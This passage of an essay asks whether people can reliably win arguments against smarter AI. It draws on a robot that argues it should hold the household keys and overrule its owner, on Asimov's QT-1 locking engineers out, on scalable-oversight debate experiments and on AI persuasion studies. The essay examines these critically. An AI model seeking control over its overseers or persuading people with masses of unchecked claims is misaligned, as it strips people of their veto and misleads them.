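# Could a person win an argument against a smarter machine?

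## The household robot, its owner and the argument to be tested

A person who disagrees with a machine that reasons better than they do faces a problem in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. Versions of this problem are old. Patients disagree with surgeons, and clients with their tax lawyers, and most of them cope by asking for a second opinion, looking into the expert's record, or waiting to see how things turn out. A machine that argued better than any person available could make all of these methods harder to rely on. The person might be unable to show that the machine was wrong, and might have no way to tell that it was right except that its argument sounded good.

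In *The Ethics Of The 'Singularity'* (2015), Alva Noë, a philosopher at Berkeley, imagined people having to persuade independent machines, smarter than themselves, that human beings matter at all. "But can we win this argument?" he asked. He found the prospect scary, though he allowed that smarter machines might also be more reasonable. Nick Bostrom, by contrast, proposed a principle in 2014 that the EA Forum summarises as saying humanity should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs would be more likely to be true than ours. A superintelligence is a machine far beyond human ability in nearly every field, and deferring to it means accepting a claim because the machine makes it, instead of assessing the claim oneself. On Bostrom's principle, a person who tried to win the argument would usually be making a mistake.

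### Four disputes in one house

Suppose someone owns a household robot that cooks, runs the heating, reads the post and keeps the accounts. It knows more than its owner about almost everything and reasons faster. It also argues better, because it anticipates objections and picks the example most likely to persuade its owner. It sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. The owner still has a veto and can stop the robot from acting, whoever has the better argument.

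The robot in this house does what its owner tells it, but it argues first, and the two disagree on four matters. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* is about a separate question, whether a robot should obey when its distracted owner gives it a mistaken instruction about a bottle of olive oil.

The boiler comes first. The robot claims that it leaks carbon monoxide and that the owner should shut it down tonight; the owner thinks it is fine. Carbon monoxide has no colour and no smell, so the owner's senses are useless here, but a cheap meter would settle the matter in minutes. That makes this a checkable claim: one whose truth the owner can test at bearable cost, without relying on the robot's word. (The last condition matters. If the robot chooses the meter, places it and reads out the number, the owner is back to taking its word.)

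The robot also recommends that the owner move their pension to a different fund, and has written a 300-page analysis in support. The owner could probably understand any one page with an evening and a finance dictionary, but it would be much harder to understand all 300 and check whether they form a coherent argument. Waiting to see how the fund performs would not help much either, because luck can make a bad fund outperform a good one for ten years.

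The gift is a different sort of problem because the robot is making a moral claim, that the owner ought to give away half their savings, and people have no agreed test for moral claims. The argument might be short and contain no word that the owner doesn't understand. But no meter can check its conclusion, and a second opinion from a moral philosopher would depend mostly on which philosopher the owner asked.

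In the last dispute, the robot claims that it should hold the keys, along with a standing power to overrule the owner, because the household would then go better. This is partly a prediction, so in principle the owner could test it, but the full test requires handing over the keys. If the prediction is false, the owner learns this only after giving up the veto that would have let them put things right. Handing over the keys would also affect the other three disputes, because a robot that can overrule its owner no longer has to persuade anyone about the boiler, for example.

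### Asimov's "Reason"

Isaac Asimov's story "Reason" (*Astounding Science-Fiction*, April 1941) has most of this in it. It takes place on a space station about a mile across, which collects energy from the Sun and beams it to Earth and other planets. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan, have just assembled a new type of robot, QT-1, from parts their employer shipped to them. They call it Cutie. If it can run the station alone, nobody will need to live there again. A week after they switch it on, it tells them it doubts they made it.

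Powell opens a shutter, shows QT-1 the stars and tells it about Earth. QT-1 finds this too complicated and implausible to accept and goes away to think. Two days later it comes back with an argument. It starts, as Descartes did, with the one thing it cannot doubt, which is that it exists because it thinks. It then considers what caused it to exist. The engineers are soft and weak, fall unconscious every day and get their energy from food. QT-1 is strong and always awake, and it uses electricity with almost no waste. Nobody in the room disputes these facts. QT-1 adds a principle it calls self-evident, that "no being can create another being superior to itself", and concludes that the engineers did not make it. It reasons that its maker must be more powerful than it is, and settles on the Energy Converter, which is the most powerful thing in sight and which everyone on the station serves. QT-1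 names it the Master. It accepts Powell's account that people once ran the station by themselves and that robots gradually replaced them, but it explains this history differently. It says the Master made humans first, as the easiest type, then the simpler robots, and finally QT-1.

It preaches this to the station's other robots, and twenty of them kneel before the machinery and recite that QT-1 is the Master's prophet. When Donovan spits on the equipment, they carry him out, and QT-1 bars both men from the control room. An electron storm is about to cross the Earth beam, and a deviation too small to see would burn hundreds of square miles of the planet. Powell concludes that they have forty-eight hours to persuade QT-1 to let them back to the controls.

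QT-1 has an answer to each piece of evidence the engineers produce. Powell points out that some of the specks outside turn into disks in a telescope. QT-1 replies that the beams go to those specks, and that the magnification is there to help with aiming. Asked where the extra stars come from when a telescope shows more than the naked eye can see, QT-1 refuses to waste its time on the optical illusions of instruments. Donovan asks what the beams are for if there are no planets to receive them, and is told that the Master's purposes are not for anyone to probe. The engineers then spend hours building a simple robot in front of QT-1, switch it on, and ask whether QT-1 now believes that they made it. QT-1 says no, because they only put together parts that the Master had made. The station's library explains where the parts came from, but QT-1 has read every book in it and believes the Master supplied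 them to comfort creatures who cannot reason.

At this point Powell gives up and goes to bed, though he understands what has gone wrong. He tells Donovan that anyone can prove anything by strict logic "if you pick the proper postulates", and QT-1 has picked different ones. *Rationalism vs. Empiricism*, a UNC Charlotte course page, describes the quarrel as one between a rationalist, who deduces conclusions from assumptions he does not question, and two empiricists, who go by what they observe. On this reading, the demonstrations fail because the engineers keep offering observations to a robot that has already decided which observations may count.

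QT-1's reasoning has visible flaws. Its supposedly self-evident principle is false, and the engineers know this because they built the counterexample themselves. QT-1 says it accepts nothing on authority, yet it places the Master's purposes beyond question. It also trusts the dials in the control room but dismisses the telescope. Powell and Donovan can't lead it to see any of this because they have no suitable starting point that it shares. In the story, the engineers are clearly right, since Earth exists and a relief ship is on its way from there.

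The storm arrives early, while QT-1 is at the controls. Afterwards QT-1 brings Powell the day's readings as a kindness, and he sees that it held the beam on target to within a ten-thousandth of a millisecond of arc, a hundredth of the deviation that would have caused disaster. QT-1 does not understand why he is pleased, because it believes it was keeping the dials level as the Master wished. Donovan still objects that nobody can trust a station to a robot that does not believe in Earth. Powell asks whether QT-1 can handle the station, and when Donovan admits that it can, Powell no longer cares what it believes. By the time they leave, he is planning to have QT-1 teach the cult to new robots of the same type before they are posted to other stations.

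Asimov revised the story nine years later, and the change affects how reasonable Powell's trust seems. In the magazine version, his evidence is the robot's performance in one storm, plus the observation that human operators only ever followed the dials too. Asimov (1950), the version in *I, Robot*, gives him a further reason. By then Asimov's robots obeyed built-in laws. The first forbids them to harm people or let them come to harm, and the second requires obedience unless that would break the first. Powell now works out that QT-1 *had* to shut the men out, whatever it told itself about the Master, because it could hold the beam steadier than they could. He did not get this knowledge of how the robot works by debating with QT-1, and he did not have it in time in either version. The two men could learn nothing by watching the storm through a window, since even a disastrous deviation would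 have been too small to see. They found out that they could trust the robot with the beam only from the readings it brought them afterwards, when they could no longer have done anything about it. The owner who hands over the keys would find out in much the same way.

### What counts as winning

Powell is right but loses the argument, or at least feels that he has lost. "Winning an argument" can mean that one's view is true. It can also mean persuasion, which is changing what a listener believes or does, regardless of what is true. Or it can mean leaving the other side without a reply by giving an unanswerable argument, one in which the listener can find no fault, whether or not it has one.

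The story shows that persuasion need not depend on truth, since Powell is right about Earth but persuades no robot on the station, while QT-1 persuades twenty of them of something false. The standard example of an argument that people can't answer but still don't believe comes from David Hume, writing about George Berkeley, a fellow philosopher who denied that matter exists apart from minds. In a note in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume wrote that Berkeley's arguments "admit of no answer and produce no conviction" (Burnham, 2006). People read Berkeley, fail to find the mistake, and go on believing in material objects. Hume did not think that all sceptical arguments were like this. An oar looks bent in water, but anyone who allows for the water can explain why, so that example shows only that the senses sometimes need correcting. He thought other arguments against the senses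 were more profound and harder to deal with.

The same speech can affect two listeners differently. After QT-1 dismisses the library as evidence, Powell has no reply left but still thinks the robot is talking nonsense. Donovan asks in a hushed voice whether it might be right after all, and his only stated reason is that it sounds so confident.

The standard for winning a household argument should be one the owner has some chance of meeting, and persuading the robot would be a lot to ask. An owner who is right wins if they still hold their view when the argument ends and act on it. In the argument about the boiler, that would count as a win even if the owner stammered throughout and did not persuade the robot.

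Whether the owner can win *reliably* is a question about a rate. One victory proves little, because even a very strong opponent sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that in a hundred disputes the robot is right in ninety and the owner in ten. An owner who always gives way ends up with the right answer ninety times but wins none of the ten disputes in which they were right. An owner who never gives way wins all ten but ends up with the right answer only ten times. So there are two rates to measure, how often the owner ends up with the right answer and how often they win when they are right. An owner can do very well on one and very badly on the other.

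Checking helps with both. Suppose that forty of the hundred claims are checkable and that the owner was right about four of them. If the owner checks all forty and gives way on the rest, they end up right ninety-four times (forty by checking, and fifty-four because the robot was right), and they win four of the ten disputes in which they were right. These totals treat every claim as equally important. If the keys are among the six claims on which the owner wrongly gave way, that mistake may matter more than being right about the other ninety-four.

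### The argument

The pessimistic case about the owner has four premises and two conclusions.

1. A smarter machine is better than a person at finding, choosing and presenting arguments.
2. Whoever is better at this usually convinces the other side, right or wrong.
3. The owner cannot check the robot's claims in any other way.

First conclusion: the owner cannot reliably win, even when the owner is right.

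4. Someone who can neither answer an argument nor check it has no good reason to hold out against it.

Second conclusion: the owner must give way, in belief and in action.

The first conclusion concerns the ten disputes in which the owner was right, and premises 1 to 3 support it. If the robot is the better arguer, and better arguers usually convince people of falsehoods as readily as of truths, then the robot will talk the owner out of most of their correct opinions unless the owner has something besides the argument to go on. According to premise 3, the owner has nothing else. That is plainly too strong as a general claim, because the owner can check the meter. It is much more plausible for disputes about the gift or the keys, so the argument may be sound for some disputes and unsound for others. Premise 2 is a claim about how people respond to skilled arguers, and experiments on persuasion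 by machines can test it.

Premise 4 is about what a person has good reason to do, so no experiment could establish it. Hume's remark does not refute it either. Burnham reads "conviction" in that remark psychologically, to mean that people are unable to believe what the sceptic tells them, but they might still be unreasonable to hold out.

Bostrom's principle leads to much the same conclusion as premise 4, but for a different reason. Bostrom would defer to the machine because it is more likely to be right. Premise 4 requires only that the owner has run out of replies and has no means of checking, which could happen even with a machine that is usually wrong, if it is glib enough. The more careful defences of deference rely on Bostrom's reason. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems qualify as "Artificial Epistemic Authorities", partly because of their demonstrated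 reliability, and asks when people should defer to them over human experts. Powell had evidence of such reliability after the storm, though only from a single night.

*Judging AGI Output*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence, rejects the suggestion that people should take a machine's word because it is smarter when its answer is too complex for them to follow. The post raises the question of how people who could not work out the answer themselves would choose between several such machines that gave different answers, since the machines' being smarter would be a reason to accept all of them. In *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, Tsai and Ku (2024) propose a middle position, in which people heed a superintelligence's output whenever possible while exercising their own reason as much as possible (phronesis is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom). This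 is attractive, but it is least definite where the owner most needs guidance, after they have listened carefully, thought as hard as they can, and still disagree.

The second conclusion also has two parts, a belief and an action, and a person can accept either without the other. The owner can shut the boiler down for the night while thinking that the robot is probably mistaken, because a cold evening does little harm and carbon monoxide kills. The owner might also come to believe that the robot would run the house better, but keep the keys in case the robot has talked them into that belief.

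## What it means for a machine to be smarter than a person

Premise 1 is that a smarter machine is better than a person at finding, choosing and presenting arguments. A machine can be smarter than its owner in several ways, and some are much more useful in an argument than others, so the premise needs examining even though it sounds true almost by definition. *The Creation of a Superintelligence and the End of Inquiry* (Billie Pritchett, 2015) quotes Bostrom's definitions of three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and its thinking is vastly better in quality. Bostrom's list leaves out knowledge, which is probably the advantage the owner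 would notice first.

### Speed, knowledge, numbers and quality

*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom says that a mind running ten thousand times faster than a human brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, if the owner takes ten minutes to think of a reply, the robot gets the equivalent of sixty-nine days to prepare. It can write the 300-page pension analysis, list the owner's likely objections and draft an answer to each while the owner is still looking for the finance dictionary. Fast thinking doesn't speed up the rest of the world, though. The robot still can't know the carbon monoxide level in the house without a reading, and it has to wait ten years to see a pension fund's returns over that period.

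*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, uses medicine to show how much more a machine could know than a person. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, gets through 100,000 visits in twenty years. Britain's National Health Service deals with about that many people in 3.6 hours, so a system that learned from a year of its data would have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of practice. A robot with that much experience of boilers could tell the owner how often this model leaks and what the early signs are. It would also have a great many true examples to choose from, and could mention only the alarming ones. Knowledge would do less to settle whether the owner should make the gift. The robot might know exactly what half the owner's savings would do for a particular charity,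 and the owner could accept all of that and still deny having a duty to give so much.

Extra minds help most when a task splits into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one. The pension analysis splits well, since a hundred copies of the robot could take three pages each, though something would still have to check that the pages were consistent. MIRI imagines a rack of computers as several villages of Einsteins, all of whom quickly learn whatever one of them discovers. But copies that share everything they know will tend to share their mistakes too, so an owner who wants a second opinion about the boiler may get little more from a thousand of them than from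 one. Adding minds may also achieve less than expected. A commenter on the reading-group guide claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and another replied that earlier scientists had simply taken the easy discoveries.

Quality of thought is harder to describe. *Superintelligence 5* explains it by comparison with other animals. Just as people can do intellectual work that animals can't, a quality superintelligence could do work that is beyond people in practice. In the dispute about the gift or the keys, such a robot might raise a consideration that no moral philosopher has ever thought of, but it would still have to explain it in words that this particular owner could follow. A chess engine can win with a move that nobody in the hall understands, but an argument that the owner can't follow at all won't change their mind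 unless they defer to the robot about the conclusion.

Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the others, so in the long run they could all accomplish the same things. An argument about whether to shut the boiler down tonight is too short for that to happen, so it matters which advantage the robot has.

Any of these advantages might also fail to turn into influence. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, had pointed out that Stephen Hawking was far smarter than a cat but not overwhelmingly good at predicting what one would do, and even less able to control it. MIRI replied that people are easier to persuade than cats because they routinely act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. That seems right, but an owner needs the same habit to learn anything from the robot. An owner could become as hard to persuade as a cat by ignoring everything the robot said, as the owner who never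 gives way does, but that owner ended up with the right answer in only ten disputes out of a hundred.

### Expecting to lose without knowing how

People may have good reason to expect a smarter machine to change their mind even if, as they often object, they can't imagine what it would say. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, set out the underlying puzzle in *Belief in Intelligence*. He was too weak a chess player to predict Garry Kasparov's moves. He could only guess the best move he could see, and he would guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster. So it isn't obvious what he expects to happen differently when he believes that Kasparov is the stronger player.

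The stronger a player is, the less sure a weaker observer can be about the next move, since an observer who could predict every move could play just as well by making those moves. But the observer can be surer about who will win. Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, many of them about AI, calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once proposed a story about a person with amplified intelligence, and an editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

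Arbital's illustration uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, and an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer writes down how likely they think Deep Blue is to make each of the legal moves. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations about each player's next move, but they should expect to lose to Deep Blue and could well beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move the observer thought unlikely, it is probably just a bad move. An unlikely move by Deep Blue is probably better than the observer realized, so the observer should expect to do worse than before.

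The owner can reason in the same way about an unexpected argument, as long as they are careful about what the robot is aiming at. Deep Blue chooses moves that win games. If the robot chooses arguments that will get it the keys, an argument the owner didn't expect is probably persuasive, but that isn't evidence that the household would go better. The surprise is a reason for the owner to think again if the robot instead chooses arguments because they are sound. The owner hears the same words in both cases, so the words alone don't show how the robot chose them.

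Arbital allows an exception for domains that are very simple and closed off from everything else, where a person may already know the best way to play. No machine, however intelligent, can beat someone who plays noughts and crosses correctly. The boiler dispute is close to this once the owner has bought a meter and knows how to read it.

### Putting numbers on the gap

Chess players measure differences in strength with Elo ratings, named after Arpad Elo, the physics professor who devised them. If a player's opponent has a rating d points higher, the weaker player's expected score is:

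expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A win counts as one and a draw as a half. With no gap between the players, each has an expected score of 0.5. The weaker player's expected score falls to 1/11, or about 0.09, when the gap d is 400 points, and to 1/101, or about 0.01, when d is 800. Every further 400 points makes the weaker player's odds ten times worse, but the expected score never reaches zero.

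Now suppose that being right is worth something in an argument, as an extra piece is in chess. Let it be worth t points, so that an owner who is right argues as if the gap were only d − t. If the capability gap between owner and robot is 600 points, the formula gives these results:

| Value of being right (t) | Remaining gap (d − t) | Owner's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 400 | 0.09 |
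| 400 | 200 | 0.24 |
| 600 | 0 | 0.50 |

This is only an illustration, and the values of t are made up. Elo ratings mean something only within the group of players whose games produced them, and owners and robots have no league table. A game of chess also has a loser, while two people can both come out of an argument better informed. Still, the numbers show what the pessimist has to establish. Out of the ten disputes in which the owner was right, they would win about one if t were 200 and about five if it were 600. It isn't enough for the pessimist to show that the robot is a much better arguer. The gap has to be large compared with the help that the owner gets from being right. (When the robot is right, the robot gets the t points, and nobody should mind that.)

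t is unlikely to be zero in every dispute. Someone defending a false claim has to explain away whatever evidence turns up, so looking for more is riskier for them than for someone defending a true claim. QT-1 managed to explain the evidence away for days, but only by dismissing one piece after another. In the boiler dispute, the owner has a meter, so t is large enough that the robot's skill hardly matters. For the gift, t may be close to zero because there is no agreed test.

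The size of t might also depend on d. A robot that argues better may be better at hiding the weak point in a false case. If so, t shrinks as d grows, and both changes hurt the owner. Or the truth may be an equal advantage against any opponent. We can't tell which from the formula, because t and d are both inputs to it.

### A knight's head start

In chess, at least, people can measure what a handicap is worth. One version of the chess engine Leela was trained to start with pieces missing. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes this version starting without a knight and beating an international master, a strong professional-level player. The tournament report estimates that a person with a knight's head start would need a rating of about 2600 to break even in a slow, classical game. Only about 230 people in the world had a rating that high in July 2015.

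Leela was much more vulnerable with two knights missing. In five games, each side won once and three were drawn. Three of the games were against children of 12 or 13 whose ratings were probably too low, and the author guesses that the break-even rating against established adults would be nearer 2000. If both estimates are right, the second knight is worth about 600 rating points. That figure is rough because the estimates rest on very few games, but it suggests that a big enough advantage can cancel out even an enormous difference in skill. One of the draws happened because the computer crashed, a kind of unreliability that a rating for playing strength doesn't measure.

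An amateur's account of losing to Leela, in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, may be more useful to the owner than the ratings. The amateur says that playing Leela feels like playing while tired, because they keep blundering. When they win, it doesn't seem to have been very hard, yet more often than not Leela overcomes the huge disadvantage it started with. An owner who was right about the keys could lose the argument in the same way, by making one small concession after another, without the robot saying anything brilliant.

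The owner is worse off than the chess player in one respect. A player who is a knight ahead can see the advantage on the board and knows to swap pieces and avoid complications. An owner who is right can't be sure of it in the same way, because being right feels just like being confident and wrong. Leela is also far better than nearly all experts at one skill, playing a closed game with fixed rules, which doesn't show whether it could give sensible advice about a pension.

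### Whether general ability makes a better debater

Premise 1 assumes that general intelligence carries over into skill at arguing. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this with language models in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. In their debate game, two models argued opposite sides of a question for three rounds. A third model, the judge, read the transcript and decided which side was correct, without seeing any article the question was based on. Engels and colleagues took twenty questions from each of four datasets and gave every model one Elo rating as a debater and another as a judge. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, as a stand-in for general ability.

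On three of the four datasets, models with more general ability were better judges, but they were no better at getting judges to choose the wrong side. On the fourth, BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, neither skill varied much with general ability.

More intelligent debaters didn't earn higher ratings. Engels and colleagues say they expected this, because in a debate a cleverer case for the wrong answer meets a cleverer case for the right one. The household robot's only opponent is its owner, who is also the judge. So although the result seems to count against premise 1, it doesn't show that a smarter robot would be no better at misleading its owner. The experiment does suggest that the listener's ability makes a difference, at least when someone is arguing the other side.

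The judges were machines too, and the strongest model in the experiment was a version of GPT-4o, which is far behind the best systems of late 2026. Engels and colleagues also estimated that, with a gap of 400 points in general ability, this kind of oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a judge who tossed a coin. That estimate is a projection from lines fitted to their results, and the models they tested spanned only 274 points.

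### Whether some arguments are beyond people

So far the owner has been able to follow what the robot says. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that human minds cannot solve certain problems, possibly including how the mind relates to the body and whether people have free will. On this view, called cognitive closure, the obstacle is the structure of the mind, so more data wouldn't remove it. Pritchett also thinks that human inquiry has built-in limits, and asks readers to try to imagine a fifth dimension of space. If they are right, a robot with a differently structured mind might have a sound argument that no owner could understand.

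Mathematicians calculate in five dimensions all the time without being able to picture them, so the example of the fifth dimension is not entirely convincing. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch makes the much broader claim that people can understand anything that can be explained. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if the problem is speed or memory, people can use computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. He thinks brains are already universal, meaning that with enough time and storage they could carry out any computation that a computer can. In his view, claiming that there is a limit no such aid could overcome amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

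An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast raised the objection that plenty of people never understand quantum computing. Deutsch accepted that some people with brain damage would need better hardware, but said that if as many as 24 per cent of the population couldn't do some task, the cause would have to be their software, by which he means roughly the ideas and habits of thought they have picked up.

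Deutsch's argument is strongest against the idea of a barrier that no amount of help could get past, and weaker on what counts as understanding. A patient person with a big enough notebook could follow rules for moving symbols around and reach the correct answer to a problem they didn't understand. They would have computed the answer, but they couldn't explain it or notice if one of the rules was silly. The universality of computation is therefore not enough to prove Deutsch's point, though this doesn't refute him, because he says that people can create explanations as well as compute.

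The more pressing limit for the owner is time. Suppose the robot's case for holding the keys has a million simple steps, and the owner takes ten seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take about 347 eight-hour days, well over a year of full-time work. An owner who misread one step in ten thousand would make about a hundred mistakes. A robot that thought ten thousand times faster could go through the same steps in less than seventeen minutes. Even if Deutsch is right that the owner could understand every step, the owner would have to decide about the keys after checking only a few, unless they could leave the checking to a program they had reason to trust, as sometimes happens in mathematics.

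## Whether the better arguer convinces people of falsehoods

Premise 2 is that whoever is better at arguing usually convinces the other side, whether or not they are right. People who argue for a living have claimed this for more than two thousand years. In Plato's *Gorgias* (W.R.M. Lamb's translation, 1925), the orator Gorgias says that he has often gone with his brother or other doctors to see patients who refused medicine or surgery, and persuaded them when the doctor couldn't. He adds that an orator competing against a doctor before a city's assembly for the post of physician would get it if he wanted it.

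The two boasts describe opposite results. If the doctor was right, the patients came to accept good advice, but the city would end up with a physician who knew no medicine. Gorgias thinks one skill produces both results. He compares it to boxing, which a man can use against an enemy or his own father.

Socrates asks whom the orator would convince. Gorgias says a crowd, and concedes that this means people who know nothing about medicine, since anyone who did would find the doctor at least as convincing. He is then defending only the claim that a skilled speaker can convince people of a falsehood when they don't know the subject, which is narrower than premise 2. The owner knows very little about pension funds, so even this narrower claim would mean that a skilled speaker could convince the owner of a falsehood about them.

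### Machines against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether language models now have more of this skill than people who practise it seriously. The experiments comprised 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered each experiment, recording their plans before collecting the data.

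In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a partner for about fourteen minutes, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or a language model, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion as how much further participants moved towards the partner's side than the control group did.

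The human persuaders included ordinary volunteers, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants for about an hour and a half, and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and a typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

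The models were more persuasive than all four groups. They moved people by about 14 points on average in the first two experiments, 6.0 points more than the debaters did. In the third, they beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's persuasiveness and found nobody who did better than the AI.

They then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, look through their own results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The debaters still lost by 4.1 points. The same experiment included a version of the AI that had to write messages about as long as a debater's and wait about as long before sending them.

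| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |

The restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters, but it was still persuasive. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, from about 14 to nearly 10, which is roughly what some of the best debaters in the world achieved after practising against the machine.

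The fourth experiment used real money, and it comes closest to the dispute about the gift. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to a canvasser from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Others first talked to a version of Claude instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

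This shows that the AI could get people to give away money as well as move a slider on a screen. But giving away some of a pound one has just received is a much smaller decision than giving away half one's savings, and Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation low-stakes. When they offered the participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor Claude had any detectable effect on what people gave.

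### Better reasoning or more claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it made more factual claims in each conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims, and about 12 when they restricted it. The restriction also lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, about twice as much as it lowered their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was or how well the AI understood them.

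The same pattern appeared among the human persuaders. Across thirteen groups of people and models, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75 per cent. Once Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between the AI and the people.

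This is a correlation between thirteen averages, and a persuader who makes more claims probably differs in other ways too. When the AI was restricted, it was slower and briefer and also gave fewer facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, adds some support because it also linked the number of claims to persuasion. The researchers assigned the models' instructions at random, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the link.

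It is less clear why more claims should persuade people more. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which their data can't distinguish. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the point that matters to a particular listener, or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The first two could be good ways to change one's mind if the claims were true. Someone who heard ten independent and accurate reasons for switching pension funds ought to be more confident than someone who heard one. But a false case can also have a long list of arguments, so the length of the list is a poor guide to whether the case is true.

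Participants seem to have been very bad at noticing which claims were true. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate with how strongly participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Participants also had little time to check, since 37 claims in fourteen minutes is about one every 23 seconds. Spending two minutes checking each claim would take about an hour and a quarter.

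Telling a model to supply more information may also make it less accurate. In *AI Bots Have Become Frighteningly Good at Political Propaganda*, a Bloomberg column covered by the Bulgarian site investor.bg, Parmy Olson reports that accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when researchers told a version of GPT-4 to overwhelm people with information. She compares this to the "Gish gallop", a debating tactic named after the creationist Duane Gish, in which a speaker produces facts and statistics faster than the other person can sort through them.

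None of this shows that the AI reasoned better than the debaters. When it had to write at their length and speed, it did about as well as they did after coaching, which suggests that most of its lead came from how much it wrote. Some of the lead may also have come from making the debaters type. Hackenburg and colleagues stopped people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply, so that all their messages would be their own. A debater who took 95 seconds to send 54 words could have said them aloud in about 20. The AI's lead might be much smaller in a spoken argument, but these experiments didn't include one.

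On Hackenburg and colleagues' figures, a robot that kept its arguments short would still be about as persuasive as a world-class debater. The owner could nevertheless ask it to be brief, as Socrates does when he agrees to talk to Polus, a younger admirer of Gorgias, on condition that Polus gives up his long speeches. This seems a sensible rule for a household, and it would be easy to enforce on the 300-page pension analysis.

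An older model did less well against trained debaters. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Two speakers took opposite sides of a motion, and five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. Llama won 51.2 per cent of its debates and came sixth out of 21. The raters generally scored it higher than the human debaters on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on evidence, originality and most other measures of substance.

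The two results are hard to compare directly because Llama was weaker than the models in the later experiments, and someone who knew how to find weak points replied to each of its speeches. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had to find the weak points themselves, as the owner does. Still, Llama's results fit the idea that a machine can sound better than a person without having a better case.

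The volume of facts a model presents doesn't fully explain how well it persuades. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one run in the days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other in the days after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants were people who suspected a conspiracy. Some talked with a model that tried to change their minds, some read a list of the known facts, and others chatted with a model about an unrelated topic. In both experiments, the debunking conversation reduced belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with the unrelated chat, and by about 6 compared with the list.

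After the Trump shooting, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, so the model had few facts to offer. It relied more on asking questions and recommending caution than models had in conversations about older conspiracy theories. People apparently got something from talking to it that they didn't get from reading the facts, and some of that may have been good reasoning. Pointing out how little is known is a good argument against being sure of a plot three days after the event.

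### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Most policy disagreements have no answer key, so Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't show that the AI had moved people towards false conclusions. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used quiz questions instead. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most had a chat partner, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew the advice might be unhelpful and weren't allowed to look anything up.

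| Partner | Correct answers when partner argued for the right one | Correct answers when partner argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
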